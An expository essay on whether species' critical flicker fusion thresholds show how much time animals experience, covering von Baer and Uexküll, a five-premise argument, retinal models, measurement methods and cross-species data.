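# Flicker fusion thresholds across species as evidence about experienced speed

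## The argument from flicker perception to experienced time

A light that flashes 100 times a second looks steady to a human, but a pied flycatcher, a small songbird, sees it flicker. Biologists describe this difference using a threshold called the critical flicker fusion frequency (CFF), which is the highest rate, in flashes per second (hertz, Hz), at which an observer can still tell a flickering light from a steady one. In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen puts the human CFF at around 60 Hz and the pied flycatcher's at 146 Hz.

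Some researchers treat thresholds like these as evidence about how much time an animal experiences, which is much harder to measure. The bird picks out more than twice as many flashes in a second as a person does, so perhaps it also experiences more time in that second. If it does, measuring animal suffering in clock time undercounts the suffering of species with faster vision. The stakes could be larger for artificial minds, because electronic circuits pass signals millions of times faster than neurons do, and a computer simulation of a human brain might experience many lifetimes in a few hours.

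Temporal resolution is the shortest gap between two events at which a sense organ, a neuron or an observer still registers them as separate. Judged duration is how long someone believes or estimates that something lasted. Felt duration is how long it seems to last in the experience itself, whatever the person would estimate. Mogensen distinguishes judged from felt duration with the case of someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes, before, during and ever after, that it lasts no more than five. Her judged duration is too short, but the mistake does not make her any better off.

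Some experimental evidence suggests that felt duration and judged duration can vary independently. Mogensen cites work by the psychologists Droit-Volet and Wearden in which people's reports of time passing quickly or slowly were unrelated to their estimates of how long a sound lasted, for sounds of up to half a minute. The reports and estimates were related for longer periods. However, almost all published psychological research on time perception concerns judged duration, which is a problem for a debate about felt duration.

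The last term, the rate of subjective experience, is the amount of felt time an individual lives through per second of clock time, if there is such a quantity. No instrument measures felt time, and the phrase may not refer to anything that can be compared between a person and a bird.

### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than any good measurement of animal flicker perception. The embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer presented it in a lecture at the opening of the Russian Entomological Society in October 1860, which he printed in 1864 in a collection of his speeches, *Reden gehalten in wissenschaftlichen Versammlungen und kleinere Aufsätze vermischten Inhalts*. He argued that people inevitably use themselves as the standard for measuring nature. They took their units of length from feet and paces, and their most basic unit of time is the interval they need to become conscious of a sense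 impression. He estimated this interval at a sixth to a tenth of a second, which gives a person six to ten "life-moments" per second.

Von Baer noted that a rabbit's pulse is twice as fast as a human's, and that the pulse of cattle is almost twice as slow. He was certain that sensation and movement are also much faster in rabbits than in cattle, and concluded that rabbits experience considerably more in the same time. He used pulse as a proxy for the speed of perception, which he had not measured in either animal.

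He then asked his audience to imagine human lives run at other speeds. If eighty years were compressed a thousandfold, a person would be frail at 29 days old. He could follow a passing musket ball by eye, and would know of winter only from his ancestors' writings. If he was born at new moon, he would have watched the moon grow and shrink, and would expect every later night to be dark. If his life were compressed another thousandfold, it would last about forty minutes. Grass and flowers would seem as fixed as rock, and a philosopher born at six on a summer evening might warn his grandchildren that the sinking sun meant the end of the human race.

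Von Baer also imagined slower lives. A person whose life was slowed a thousandfold would live 80,000 years and see plants grow. In a life slowed a millionfold, a year would hold only 189 perceptions, each taking nearly two days. The sun would look like a glowing arc across the sky, much as a hot coal whirled in a circle looks like a ring of fire. Daylight, arriving as one flash per day, would undergo flicker fusion. The dark of each night would vanish into the light on either side of it, leaving at most a slight flicker in brightness, most noticeable in winter.

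Von Baer wanted to show that nature appears permanent only because human measures of time are short. His examples suit that purpose better than they suit the flicker argument. In each one, he stipulates that the pulse, the speed of perception and the length of life all change by the same factor. He also says explicitly that he gave his imaginary people no new senses, not even the microscopic and telescopic eyes of insects. They are ordinary humans running at a different speed. A bird with a high CFF has different eyes, and whether it also runs at a different speed is in dispute.

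In a long footnote to the lecture, von Baer distinguished the time an impression takes to reach consciousness from the time it persists afterwards. The ring of fire depends on persistence, and flicker fusion seems to as well, because flashes merge when the trace of one lasts until the next arrives. But von Baer based his unit of inner life on the time taken to reach consciousness, so a short persistence in the eye would not by itself give an animal more of his life-moments.

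In the first decades of the twentieth century, the Estonian-born biologist Jakob von Uexküll adopted the word "moment" and tied it to experiments. He used it for the stretch of time within which an animal notices no movement (Magnus 2011, *Time-plans of the organisms*). An animal with more moments per second than humans would feel the world pass more slowly than we do, and an animal with fewer would feel it pass faster. Uexküll put the human moment at one eighteenth of a second. Gerhard Brecher, a colleague of his in Hamburg, found the same value for sight, hearing and touch. Eighteen air vibrations a second blend into one note, and eighteen taps a second on the skin feel like steady pressure. Because the value was the same for each sense, Brecher concluded that the moment belongs to the nervous system as a whole.

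In one experiment, the experimenter clamped an edible snail's shell above a rubber ball floating on water, so that the snail could crawl in place, and then held a small stick to its foot. When the stick struck one to three times a second, the snail turned away. At four or more strikes a second, it began to climb onto the stick, as it would onto a still one. Uexküll inferred that the snail has three or four moments a second and that all movement looks much faster to it than to a human. He added that its own pace would not seem slow to it.

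Work on Siamese fighting fish, to which M. Beniuc contributed, came closer to a modern flicker test. A fighting fish reacts to its own mirror image, but it failed to recognise the image when it appeared eighteen times a second. The image had to appear at least thirty times a second. In another experiment, the fish learned to take food when a plain grey disc turned behind it and to expect a light blow when the disc had black and white sectors. As the sectored disc sped up, the fish grew unsure, and they treated it as grey once the sectors followed one another at intervals shorter than a fiftieth of a second. Uexküll was certain that these fish, which hunt fast prey, see all movement as if in slow motion.

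That certainty rested on comparing the fish's fiftieth of a second with the human eighteenth. Eighteen pictures a second are enough for a film to show movement, but a light has to flash much faster before it looks steady to a person. The fish's limit is lower than the human CFF of around 60 Hz, so by Uexküll's reasoning the world would look slightly speeded up to the fish. Differences in lighting could shift either number, so the comparison proves little about fighting fish. But the two human figures cast doubt on Brecher's conclusion that all the senses share a single moment, because sight alone yields eighteen a second on one task and about sixty on another.

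Journalists and press offices have since made the slow-motion interpretation familiar. Scientific American's *Small Animals Live in a Slow-Motion World*, one of many such stories in 2013, covered a comparison of flicker thresholds in 34 vertebrates. The article explains that animals with higher thresholds perceive time at a finer resolution, then uses "In other words" to introduce the claim that events appear to unfold more slowly for them. It applies the same reasoning to dogs, which take in visual information at least 25 percent faster than humans, and concludes that a year really does seem longer to a dog.

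The same step appears in Trinity College Dublin's *Some animals "see the world" more quickly than others* (2026), a press release that opens with the claim that animals "experience time itself at dramatically different speeds". The researchers studied 237 species to test how CFF varies with the way an animal moves, feeds and lives. Some scientists object to making flicker the measure of animal time. In a study described by The Debrief, a news site, they argue that flicker detection captures only a fraction of how creatures experience reality. They also want to examine how each species assembles, updates, remembers and interprets sensory information.

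### The argument in five premises

"In other words" covers a good deal of ground. Spelled out, and carried through to the conclusion about welfare, the argument runs as follows.

1. CFF measures visual temporal resolution.
2. CFF differs widely between species.
3. Animals with finer visual resolution also have faster conscious processing in general.
4. Faster conscious processing means more felt time per second of clock time.
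5. More felt time makes a pain or a pleasure count for more, other things being equal.

It follows that a second of pain counts for more in an animal with a high CFF than a second of equally intense pain in an animal with a low one.

The first two premises concern how eyes respond to flickering light, and laboratory work can settle them. Both are fairly well supported, with thresholds above 200 Hz in some insects, though the details of measurement matter. Premise 3 extends the argument from the eye to conscious experience. Much of what a nervous system does never reaches consciousness, so a fast eye might serve reflexes that steer an animal in flight without making it experience anything faster. Or the animal's visual experience might be fast while its hearing, thinking and pain run at an ordinary speed. Pain matters most for welfare, and a flashing lamp does not test it. Premise 3 would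 have direct support if Brecher had been right that one moment governs every sense.

Premise 4 depends on what felt duration is, and philosophers disagree about that. If a mind does more in each second, each second might feel longer, or it might equally feel the same length but have more in it. Data on processing speed can't settle which description is right without an account of what makes a second feel as long as it does.

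Premise 5 is an ethical claim about valenced experiences, meaning experiences that feel good or bad. A longer pain is a worse pain, but "longer" can mean longer by the clock or longer in experience, so the premise is less obvious than it first looks. Mogensen examines two accounts of felt duration that he finds plausible and argues that how long a pain feels doesn't matter in itself on either one. He knows of no other plausible account on which it would matter, though he admits he has no argument that rules one out. A reader who agrees with him could accept the other four premises and still measure a pain's duration in clock seconds.

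The argument needs all five premises, so moderate doubts about them add up. Suppose someone is sure of the first two and gives each of the other three a 70 percent chance of being true if the earlier ones are true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent.

The argument as stated also gives only the direction of the difference between species, not its size. A flycatcher's CFF is about 2.4 times a human's (146 Hz versus 60 Hz), but concluding that its pain counts 2.4 times as much requires every link to be proportional, so that doubling the CFF doubles processing speed, felt time and badness. A loose tendency for animals with faster vision to have somewhat faster minds would satisfy premise 3 but would not support the ratio. Likewise, the dog's 25 percent advantage in visual speed need not lengthen its experienced year by 25 percent, or at all.

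### Finer grain or faster flow

One difficulty comes up at almost every stage of the subject, and a little algebra makes it plain. Call the amount of felt time that a typical human lives through in an ordinary clock second one felt second. Let *s* be an individual's rate of subjective experience, in felt seconds per clock second, so that *s* = 1 for humans by definition. Then

CFF per clock second = *s* × CFF per felt second.

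The flicker fusion threshold that experimenters measure is the product of two factors. The first is how many seconds the animal feels pass per second of clock time, and the second is how many flashes it can separate in one felt second. The flycatcher's threshold is 146 flashes per second, but the flicker test doesn't determine either factor, so any two numbers whose product is 146 fit the result.

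| Rate of subjective experience (*s*) | CFF per felt second | Felt time in ten clock seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | about 60 Hz, as in humans | 24 felt seconds |
| 1.5 | about 97 Hz | 15 felt seconds |
| 1 | 146 Hz | 10 felt seconds |
| 0.5 | 292 Hz | 5 felt seconds |

In the first row, the bird has human-like grain and a much faster flow of time. In the third, its time flows as a human's does, but its vision is finer-grained. In the fourth, the bird lives through less felt time than a person, which there is no particular reason to believe but which is also consistent with the measurement. In every row, the bird can tell apart about 1,460 flashes in ten seconds of clock time, so it would pass and fail the same flicker tests.

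Suppose, by analogy, that a camera films a one-second event at 146 frames per second. If a projector plays the film at 60 frames per second, the event lasts about 2.4 seconds and the audience sees slow motion. If it plays the film at 146 frames per second, the event lasts one second and the audience sees a smoother picture at normal speed. The number of frames on the reel does not reveal how fast the projector runs. The press accounts go from the number of frames to slow motion by assuming the slower projector speed.

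The comparison with film has a weakness because a film's audience has its own sense of time, separate from the film. The flycatcher's visual experience has no separate viewer, so something about the bird's mind would have to set the speed of that experience as a projector sets the speed of a film, and it is not clear what. One theory holds that experience comes in discrete units and that felt duration depends only on their number. If that were true, and if CFF rose and fell with the number of units, the ambiguity would largely disappear, but both conditions need arguments that a flicker test cannot supply.

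William James distinguished these two possibilities in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Drawing on von Baer's calculations, he imagined a creature able to note 10,000 events in a second, where a human notes barely ten. He thought creatures might differ enormously in "the amounts of duration which they intuitively feel", and also in "the fineness of the events that may fill it". Von Baer's month-long humans differ from ordinary people only in the amount. They still have six to ten perceptions per pulse beat, so the grain is unchanged and *s* accounts for the whole factor of a thousand. An experimenter studying a real bird cannot simply stipulate that the grain is fixed, as von Baer did.

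Even if the flycatcher could talk, its report would not help much because, as Mogensen points out, time will seem to pass neither quickly nor slowly to any mind perceiving the world in its normal way. A person, a hummingbird and a simulated brain on fast hardware could all correctly report that an ordinary second feels ordinary, whatever their values of *s*. When people say that time slowed down, they are comparing an unusual experience with their own usual experience, and the flycatcher and a human have no shared usual experience to use for such a comparison.

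Mogensen addresses this by starting with changes within one individual. Some psychological variables shift when a person feels time slow down or speed up. If the normal values of those variables differ between species, that is at least a reason to think that felt time differs too. For flicker, a fairly definite test is whether a person's temporal resolution rises when time seems to slow down. If it does, a high CFF in a bird is some evidence of a high *s*. If time can seem to slow down while resolution stays the same, the flycatcher's 146 Hz may reflect only fine-grained sight.

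## What a flicker threshold measures

The argument's first premise, that CFF measures visual temporal resolution, is true, but the measured threshold also depends on the brightness of the light, noise in the visual system and how the experimenter asks the question. A typical human threshold can be 60 Hz in one laboratory and 100 Hz in another.

### Why flicker disappears

Photoreceptors, the light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye, turn light into an electrical signal. After a very brief flash, the signal takes tens of milliseconds to peak and longer to fade. Physiologists call this signal the impulse response. In *Temporal vision*, Donner (2021) compares it to a memory trace of a photon (a single particle of light), to which the traces of later photons can add.

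If flashes come five times a second, each response has mostly faded before the next begins, so the signal rises and falls steeply. At twenty flashes a second, each response begins while the last is still fading, so the signal falls less between flashes. At sixty, several responses always overlap, and their sum is almost constant, with only a small ripple at the frequency of the flashes. The signal also contains noise, random fluctuations that occur even in steady light. Once the ripple is too small to distinguish from the noise, the light looks steady.

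In the 1950s, Hendrik de Lange modelled this smoothing as a chain of stages, each of which blurs the signal a little more. Suppose a chain has *n* identical stages, each with a time constant *τ* (a measure of how sluggishly it reacts). If a light brightens and dims smoothly *f* times a second, the fraction of its ripple that survives the chain is

remaining ripple = 1 / (1 + (2π*fτ*)²)^(*n*/2).

For example, the impulse response of a chain of four 10-millisecond stages peaks 30 milliseconds after a flash. If the lamp swings between complete darkness and twice its average brightness, the ripple shrinks as follows.

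| Flicker rate | Ripple, as a share of the average signal |
|---|---|
| 10 Hz | 51% |
| 20 Hz | 15% |
| 40 Hz | 1.9% |
| 60 Hz | 0.43% |
| 80 Hz | 0.14% |

If noise hides any ripple below 0.5 percent, flicker vanishes at about 58 Hz. But the ripple itself never quite reaches zero. Even at 1,000 Hz, about six parts in a hundred million remain, and an observer with no noise at all could detect them. Donner makes the point in general form: a noise-free linear system would have no CFF. (In a linear system, the responses to separate flashes simply add up, and twice the light gives twice the response.)

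The threshold therefore depends on noise as well as speed. Halving the noise in this model raises the threshold from 58 to 69 Hz, although no stage reacts faster. Halving the time constant doubles the threshold, to 115 Hz. One animal could have a higher CFF than another because its photoreceptors are quicker or because its signal is less noisy, and a flicker test alone can't show which.

A related measure, integration time, is the interval over which a visual system adds up incoming light into one response. Experimenters estimate it by finding the dimmest pulse of light that an observer can detect, then lengthening the pulse. A longer pulse can be dimmer and still be visible, up to the point where extra length no longer helps. In theory, the integration time equals the area under the impulse response divided by its height, which is about 45 milliseconds for the four-stage chain. One cycle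 of flicker at the chain's 58 Hz threshold lasts only 17 milliseconds, so flicker can remain visible even when more than two cycles fit into one integration time.

Fusion requires only overlapping responses and some noise. The integration time need not work like the exposure of a film frame, with flashes fusing when they land in the same frame. Donner warns that such sharp borders have only limited validity and often mislead. For example, people can reliably tell apart two dim pulses of different lengths, both shorter than the integration time, even when the two are equally hard to detect. A CFF of 146 Hz is therefore not evidence that a flycatcher sees 146 frames, or has 146 of Uexküll's moments, each second.

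CFF is also the end point of the flicker sensitivity curve. To trace this curve, an experimenter reduces the contrast of the flicker at each frequency until the light looks steady. Contrast is the difference between the highest and lowest intensity divided by their sum, so a light that goes completely dark in each cycle has a contrast of 100 percent. In good light, people need the least contrast to see flicker at middle frequencies. At higher frequencies they need more and more, until even 100 percent is not enough. *Light adaptation controls visual sensitivity by adjusting the speed and gain*, which presents a model of human flicker vision, treats that point as the CFF for each light level.

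Most of what an animal looks at varies far less in brightness than a lamp switching fully on and off. In the four-stage chain, reducing the contrast to 10 percent cuts the threshold from 58 to 30 Hz. Two species with the same CFF could also have quite different sensitivity curves at lower frequencies, and so differ in how well they see the slower, fainter changes that make up most of a natural scene.

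Some of the blurring happens after the photoreceptors. Researchers have used the flicker sensitivity of dark-adapted people to calculate an impulse response that peaks after about 125 milliseconds. Responses recorded from monkey cones, the photoreceptors that serve daylight vision, peak after 35 to 60 milliseconds. Donner interprets the difference as a sign of further blurring after the cones, though a recent study of macaques found little loss of fast signals on the way to the brain.

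An experiment with added noise suggests that most of the blur arises in the retina, which contains the photoreceptors and the first nerve cells they feed. The experimenters added random fluctuations to a flickering light, strong enough to swamp the eye's own noise. The retina blurs these fluctuations just as it blurs the flicker, so its blurring no longer changes the ratio between them. With the noise added, people's sensitivity fell only slightly as frequency rose, so the steep fall in the ordinary curve must come mostly from the retina. Donner also concludes from the results that the brain detects flicker from single cycles, without adding up evidence across cycles.

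### Brightness and the Ferry–Porter law

Brighter light makes fast flicker easier to see because photoreceptors respond more quickly and more photons give a signal with proportionally less noise. In the fovea, the small central area of the human retina with the sharpest vision, integration time varies roughly as the light level to the power −0.15, so a hundredfold increase in light cuts it roughly in half.

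Over a wide range, CFF rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the light level. Ferry observed this in 1892 and Porter in 1902, and vision scientists call it the Ferry–Porter law. Donner fitted the line to human data for the fovea and obtained

CFF = 16.8 log *I* + 10.5,

where *I* is the average intensity of the light and the logarithm is to base 10. Each tenfold increase in light adds 16.8 Hz. Suppose that someone has a threshold of 60 Hz and the experimenter dims the lamp a hundredfold, which is roughly the step from an overcast day outdoors to a living room in the evening. The logarithm drops by 2, so the threshold drops by 2 × 16.8 = 33.6 Hz, to about 26 Hz. Whether time also feels different in the dimmer light is a separate question.

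The slope of the line varies with the test. Donner gives 10 to 30 Hz per tenfold change, depending on where the light falls on the retina. In *Melanopsin photoreception contributes to human visual detection, temporal and colour processing*, the limit for cone vision rose by 16.1 Hz per tenfold change, within Donner's range. In *The pattern of retinal ganglion cell dysfunction in Leber hereditary optic neuropathy*, which tested a single type of cone, the thresholds of people with normal vision rose by only 9.2 Hz per tenfold change and levelled off near 40 Hz.

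The law stops holding in very bright light. Fernandez-Alonso, Innes and Read (2023), in *Peripheral Flicker Fusion at High Luminance*, tested five people at eight light levels, the brightest about 3,000 times as intense as the dimmest. They dilated each person's right pupil and placed a flickering green disc 35 degrees to the side of where the person was looking. Thresholds rose by about 21 Hz per tenfold increase in light, then levelled off just below 90 Hz. Two people also viewed a larger disc, 10 degrees across instead of 5.7, and their thresholds levelled off near 100 Hz.

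A larger target raises the threshold because it stimulates more photoreceptors. The threshold also climbs more steeply with brightness for green light than for red. The periphery of the retina follows faster flicker than the centre if the experimenter scales the target to cover a similar number of receptors in each. Temperature strongly affects the threshold in cold-blooded animals. Amphibian photoreceptors typically speed up two- to threefold when they warm by 10°C, so a frog's threshold depends partly on room temperature.

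These influences complicate the comparison between birds and people. The 146 Hz figure for the pied flycatcher comes from the best of eight birds. *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds* (Boström et al., 2016) reports an average of 138 Hz for all eight and puts the human threshold at around 50 to 100 Hz, depending on the size of the target. The birds do have faster vision, but how much faster depends on the person they are compared with and the size of the target that person viewed. The average flycatcher's threshold is 2.3 times a human threshold of 60 Hz, but only 1.4 times one of 100 Hz.

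Some researchers reserve the term CFF for the highest threshold an animal reaches at any light level. By that standard, many published values may be too low. In *A flashing light may not be that flashy*, Lafitte, Sordello and colleagues (2022) collected 200 values for 156 species and judged that too few studies had tested enough light levels to find the true maximum. In some experiments, the lamp could not flicker fast enough to reach the animal's threshold. Studies with a low risk of bias, which more often tested several light levels, reported significantly higher thresholds than studies with a medium risk.

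Results from budgerigars show how much the brightness of the test light can matter. *The flicker fusion frequency of budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus) revisited* recounts an early experiment that used light about as bright as sunrise or sunset and found a top threshold of 74 Hz. Donner gives about 90 Hz as the species' limit. Differences between species in published tables may therefore reflect the lighting used in the tests rather than the animals' vision.

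### Trained animals and electrical recordings

A person can say when a light stops appearing to flicker, but with other animals researchers have to infer this from behavior. Boström and colleagues trained their birds to distinguish flickering lamps from constant ones and raised the frequency until the birds could no longer do so. In *ERG and Behavioral CFF in Light-Damaged Albino Rats*, Rubin, Wen and colleagues (2022) had rats swim from the narrow end of a pool towards two displays at the other end, one flickering and one steady. A hidden platform below the steady display let the rats climb out. The researchers trained the animals for 65 days and defined the threshold as the frequency at which a rat chose the steady display 75 percent of the time.

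Other behavioural tests use the reflex that turns an animal's eyes or head to follow a moving pattern. The experimenter finds the rate at which the animal stops following the pattern. These tests require no training, but a reflex is weaker evidence of conscious vision than a learned choice is.

An electroretinogram (ERG) requires no behaviour from the animal. Rubin and colleagues placed a loop of platinum wire at the rat's eye, used a second loop on the other eye as a reference, and recorded the voltage while a light flickered at rates from 1 to 40 Hz. They fitted a line to the shrinking response and took the CFF as the frequency at which the line reached 3 microvolts, close to the noise level of their recordings. Any threshold above 40 Hz, the fastest flicker they used, was therefore an extrapolation. *Glutamate transporters are involved in direct inhibitory synaptic transmission* used a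 different rule. It broke the recording down into its component frequencies and counted a flicker rate as resolved if the signal had a peak at that rate.

In principle, the ERG gives an upper limit on the flicker rate an animal can see, because a signal that the eye does not carry cannot guide behaviour. An animal may still fail to see flicker that its eye follows, since processing after the retina may lower behavioural thresholds, as Healy, McNally and colleagues (2013) point out in *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information*. In practice, a dim lamp or a noisy recording can hide part of the eye's response, so the ERG figure can be too low to serve as a limit. Rubin and colleagues know of one study, on dogs, in which the behavioural threshold was higher than the ERG threshold.

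In their own rats, the initial threshold was higher by ERG than by behaviour, as usual. It was 47.8 Hz against 40.8 Hz in bright light, and 24.7 Hz against 20.3 Hz in dim light. But the gap depended on the voltage the researchers chose as the minimum ERG response. When they required 5 microvolts instead of 3, the two methods no longer differed significantly.

Ten days of continuous light damaged some of the rats' photoreceptors. In bright conditions, the behavioural threshold then stayed lower for weeks, while the ERG threshold showed no detectable change. An eye can evidently produce a normal flicker response even when the animal has become slightly worse at detecting flicker.

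Comparisons pooled across species have shown no reliable difference between behavioural and ERG methods. Inger, Bennie and colleagues (2014) say in *Potential Biological and Ecological Effects of Flickering Artificial Light* that behavioural values are often lower, but they found no significant effect of method in 19 behavioural and 74 ERG measurements (p = 0.30). Healy and colleagues found no significant effect in 34 vertebrates, and neither did Lafitte and colleagues in a larger collection.

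This is weak evidence that the methods agree. The gap in Rubin's rats was about 20 percent, whereas thresholds in Inger's collection range from 6.7 to 400 Hz. A gap of that size could easily go unnoticed across such a wide range, especially when most species have been tested with only one method. Inger and colleagues list both kinds of measurement for some species, which allows a closer comparison.

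| Species | Behavioural threshold (Hz) | ERG threshold (Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 60 | 55 |
| Rhesus macaque | 61 | 95 |
| Domestic chicken | 63.5 to 105 | 104 |
| Rock pigeon | 77 | 100 and 143 |
| Honeybee | 200 | 240 |

The ERG figure is clearly higher than the behavioural figure in macaques, pigeons and honeybees. In chickens it is higher than all but one of the behavioural figures, and in humans it is slightly lower. The measurements come from different laboratories with different lamps, so the size of each gap means little, but the direction in most of these species fits the idea that the eye responds to some flicker that is lost later in visual processing.

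Researchers have run both tests on laying hens under better conditions. *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm* cites thresholds of 90 to 105 Hz for conscious perception and 118 to 119 Hz for "unconscious perception", which researchers measured as a physiological response. The second label goes beyond the evidence, because a retinal response at 119 Hz shows that the eye follows the flicker but not whether the hen perceives it in any sense.

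Human eyes also respond to flicker that people can't see. Inger and colleagues list studies that recorded effects of unseen flicker in the retina at rates from 76 to 162 Hz, and others that found effects in the brain. A pigeon's ERG threshold is 143 Hz, while people report a steady light at 60 Hz. Much of this difference may therefore come from measuring the pigeon's response with an electrode but asking people what they see.

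*Critical Flicker Fusion Frequency*, a review, gives 50 to 90 Hz as the human range but mentions reports of people distinguishing modulated from steady light at up to 500 Hz. Eye movements are one way this can happen. When the eye sweeps across a small flashing light, successive flashes land on different parts of the retina and leave a row of dots where a steady light would leave a streak. The person can detect the flashing from this spatial pattern, so no part of the retina has to follow 500 flashes a second.

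### Differences between people

People with healthy eyes differ widely in their thresholds. In *Quantifying variation in the temporal resolution of the visual system*, Haarlem (2025) describes an experiment that he and his colleagues first published in 2024, with 88 adults aged 18 to 35. Each person looked down a black tube at a white LED and turned a dial to raise the flicker rate until the light seemed steady. They then turned it down from 65 Hz until flicker appeared. Finally, they viewed 50 lights at ten frequencies around their provisional threshold, in random order, and said whether each looked steady. Haarlem defined the threshold as the highest frequency at which a person saw flicker 80 percent of the time.

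With this last method, thresholds ranged from 34 to 61 Hz and averaged just under 50. Forty-nine participants completed three sessions at least a day apart, and their results were fairly stable. Correlations between sessions were between 0.82 and 0.90, and differences between people accounted for about 80 percent of the variance. Women's thresholds changed more between sessions than men's, though Haarlem had not planned this analysis in advance.

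Part of the stable difference may lie in how people answer. All 50 lights were flickering, so a person who tends to say "flicker" when in doubt would get a higher threshold without seeing any better. Fernandez-Alonso and colleagues guarded against this by mixing in lights that flickered at 500 Hz, too fast for their participants to see as flicker. They then calculated sensitivity as

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

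where *H* is the proportion of test lights that a person calls flickering, *F* is the proportion of 500 Hz lights that the person calls flickering, and *z* converts each proportion into units of standard deviation. A person who says "flicker" more readily raises both terms and gains no advantage. The trained birds and rats had to choose between lamps, which largely avoids the same problem.

The threshold also depends on how researchers define it. When Fernandez-Alonso and colleagues counted flicker as visible if people saw it on 10 percent of trials instead of 50 percent, their plateaus rose by about 10 Hz.

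Taken at face value, the highest threshold among Haarlem's participants was 1.8 times the lowest. If felt time rose in proportion to CFF, one of these two people would experience nearly twice as much time as the other, and a flicker test alone is weak evidence for such a large difference.

In another study in the thesis, Haarlem asked whether athletes who track fast objects have higher thresholds. He compared 10 male players of hurling, an Irish stick-and-ball game in which the ball can travel at 160 km/h, with 12 male rowers, who don't need to follow anything by eye. The controls were 25 non-athlete men from the earlier study.

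The controls averaged 47.9 Hz, the hurlers 53.3 Hz and the rowers 55.3 Hz. Both groups of athletes were significantly above the controls, but the rowers averaged slightly higher than the hurlers, even though rowing makes few demands on vision. The difference between the two sports was not significant, but the study was too small for this to be good evidence that they don't differ. Haarlem calculated its statistical power as 0.44, so it had less than a 50% chance of detecting even a large effect.

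He suggests that cardiovascular fitness could explain the result, since the rowers trained an average of 11.3 hours a week and the hurlers 3.3. Athletes may also sleep better or smoke less, or people with fast vision may be more likely to become athletes. If fitness does raise the threshold, some of the variation in CFF reflects a person's general physical condition and has little to do with the demands on their eyes.

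### From flicker to other kinds of seeing

A high flicker threshold does not guarantee fine timing on every visual task. Haarlem gave 31 people both a CFF test and a task in which they had to detect a brief gap between two flashes. People who did well on one were no more likely to do well on the other (r = −0.13). The speed of the alpha rhythm, a brain wave of about 8 to 13 cycles a second, was related to performance on the gap task when measured with people's eyes closed, but it was not related to CFF. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest link. A lapse of attention can also make someone miss a single gap, while a flickering lamp stays on until they decide.

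Studies of *Anolis* lizards raise a similar doubt. One compared seven species and found that those preferring brighter habitats had higher CFFs. Another compared six species, including two from the first study, and found no significant difference in how well they detected motion, despite their different habitats. Donner cites the two studies as a sign that temporal performance depends on the task, and he calls flicker fusion an "unnatural measure" that is hard to relate to what animals do with their eyes.

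A CFF therefore supports a fairly narrow claim about early vision under the best conditions. In bright light and with strong flicker, the flycatchers' average of 138 Hz means that their eyes preserve a cycle of light and dark lasting about seven milliseconds well enough for a trained bird to act on it. In a shady wood, or with a fainter flicker, the birds would need a longer cycle to detect the flicker.

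## How flicker thresholds differ between species

Lighting, target size and method can shift a measured threshold by a factor of two or three, but species differ by far more than that. Haarlem lists 229 species in his thesis, from the giant African land snail at 0.6 Hz to a swallowtail butterfly at 245 Hz. So the argument's second premise, that CFF differs widely between species, is secure. The reasons for the differences are less certain, and they matter for premise 3. CFF could be a clue to the speed of an animal's brain if it reflects the animal's whole physiology, but it may be evidence of little beyond the eye if it reflects the light the animal lives in.

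| Animal | CFF (Hz) | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Crown-of-thorns starfish | 0.7 | not given in Haarlem's list |
| Cane toad | 6.7 | ERG |
| European eel | 14 | behaviour |
| Swordfish | 22 | ERG |
| Human | 60 | behaviour |
| Domestic dog | 75 | behaviour |
| Golden-mantled ground squirrel | 120 | ERG |
| Pied flycatcher (best bird) | 146 | behaviour |
| Dragonflies | 240 | ERG |

The starfish and flycatcher figures appear in Haarlem's list, and the ground squirrel figure appears in Healy and colleagues' data. The others come from Inger and colleagues.

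### Metabolic rate and body size

Healy and colleagues expected small animals with fast metabolisms to have the fastest vision. Nerve cells that signal quickly use a lot of energy, which a high metabolic rate helps to supply. Small animals can also turn and dodge quickly, while heavy animals respond too slowly to use very fine timing.

To test this, they collected maximum CFFs for 34 vertebrates, from a fish weighing a fifth of a gram to the leatherback turtle at 354 kg. For each species they recorded body mass, resting metabolic rate per gram of body, and whether it is normally active in bright or dim light. Their regression allowed for the family tree, since related species may resemble each other simply because they share ancestors. The best model was

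CFF = 118.6 − 0.2*M* + 13.2 log *q* − 41.1*D*,

where *M* is body mass in kilograms, *q* is metabolic rate in watts per gram, the logarithm is to base 10, and *D* is 1 for animals of dim habitats and 0 for the rest. For a human the formula gives about 66 Hz, close to the 60 Hz in the data. Overall, it accounts for 79 percent of the variation.

A tenfold increase in metabolic rate raises the flicker fusion threshold by 13 Hz. Metabolic rates in the sample span a factor of about 150, from sea turtles to the budgerigar, so metabolism accounts for at most 29 Hz of the difference between any two species. A dim habitat has a larger effect, lowering the threshold by 41 Hz.

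Body mass hardly affects the threshold among small animals. The formula gives a 5 kg animal a threshold only 1 Hz below that of a mouse with the same metabolic rate and habitat. The effect becomes large only in very heavy species, so the estimated effect of size depends heavily on the five species that weigh more than 90 kg, all of them marine: three sea turtles, the harp seal and the lemon shark.

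The paper classes 20 of the 34 values as coming from studies poorly suited to finding an animal's true maximum. The pattern did not change when the analysis allowed for this, or when it included brain mass for the 28 species with available data.

The formula underestimates the flicker thresholds of some small songbirds. It predicts about 93 Hz for a small bird of bright habitats with a starling's metabolic rate, but *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds* reports averages of 129 Hz for blue tits and 127 Hz for collared flycatchers. The paper concludes that natural selection favoured faster vision in these birds than their size and metabolism would predict.

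### Larger samples, with insects

Healy and colleagues studied only vertebrates. Inger and colleagues gathered 93 measurements from 81 species, including insects, spiders and crustaceans, to find out which animals can see electric lamps flicker. Their model included taxonomic class, habitat light, test method and type of lamp, which together accounted for 70 percent of the variation in thresholds. Only class and habitat light had significant effects. Animals from dim habitats averaged 32 Hz, and day-active animals averaged 92 Hz. The model did not include body size or metabolic rate.

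Lafitte and colleagues searched more systematically and covered 156 species. Their averages for each class are mostly close to those of Inger and colleagues.

| Class | Mean CFF, Inger and colleagues (Hz) | Mean CFF, Lafitte and colleagues (Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| Insects | 166 | 151 |
| Birds | 82 | 89 |
| Mammals | 65 | 42 |
| Ray-finned fishes | 46 | 52 |
| Reptiles | 43 | 45 |
| Crabs, shrimps and relatives | 34 | 27 |
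| Sharks and rays | 26 | 27 |

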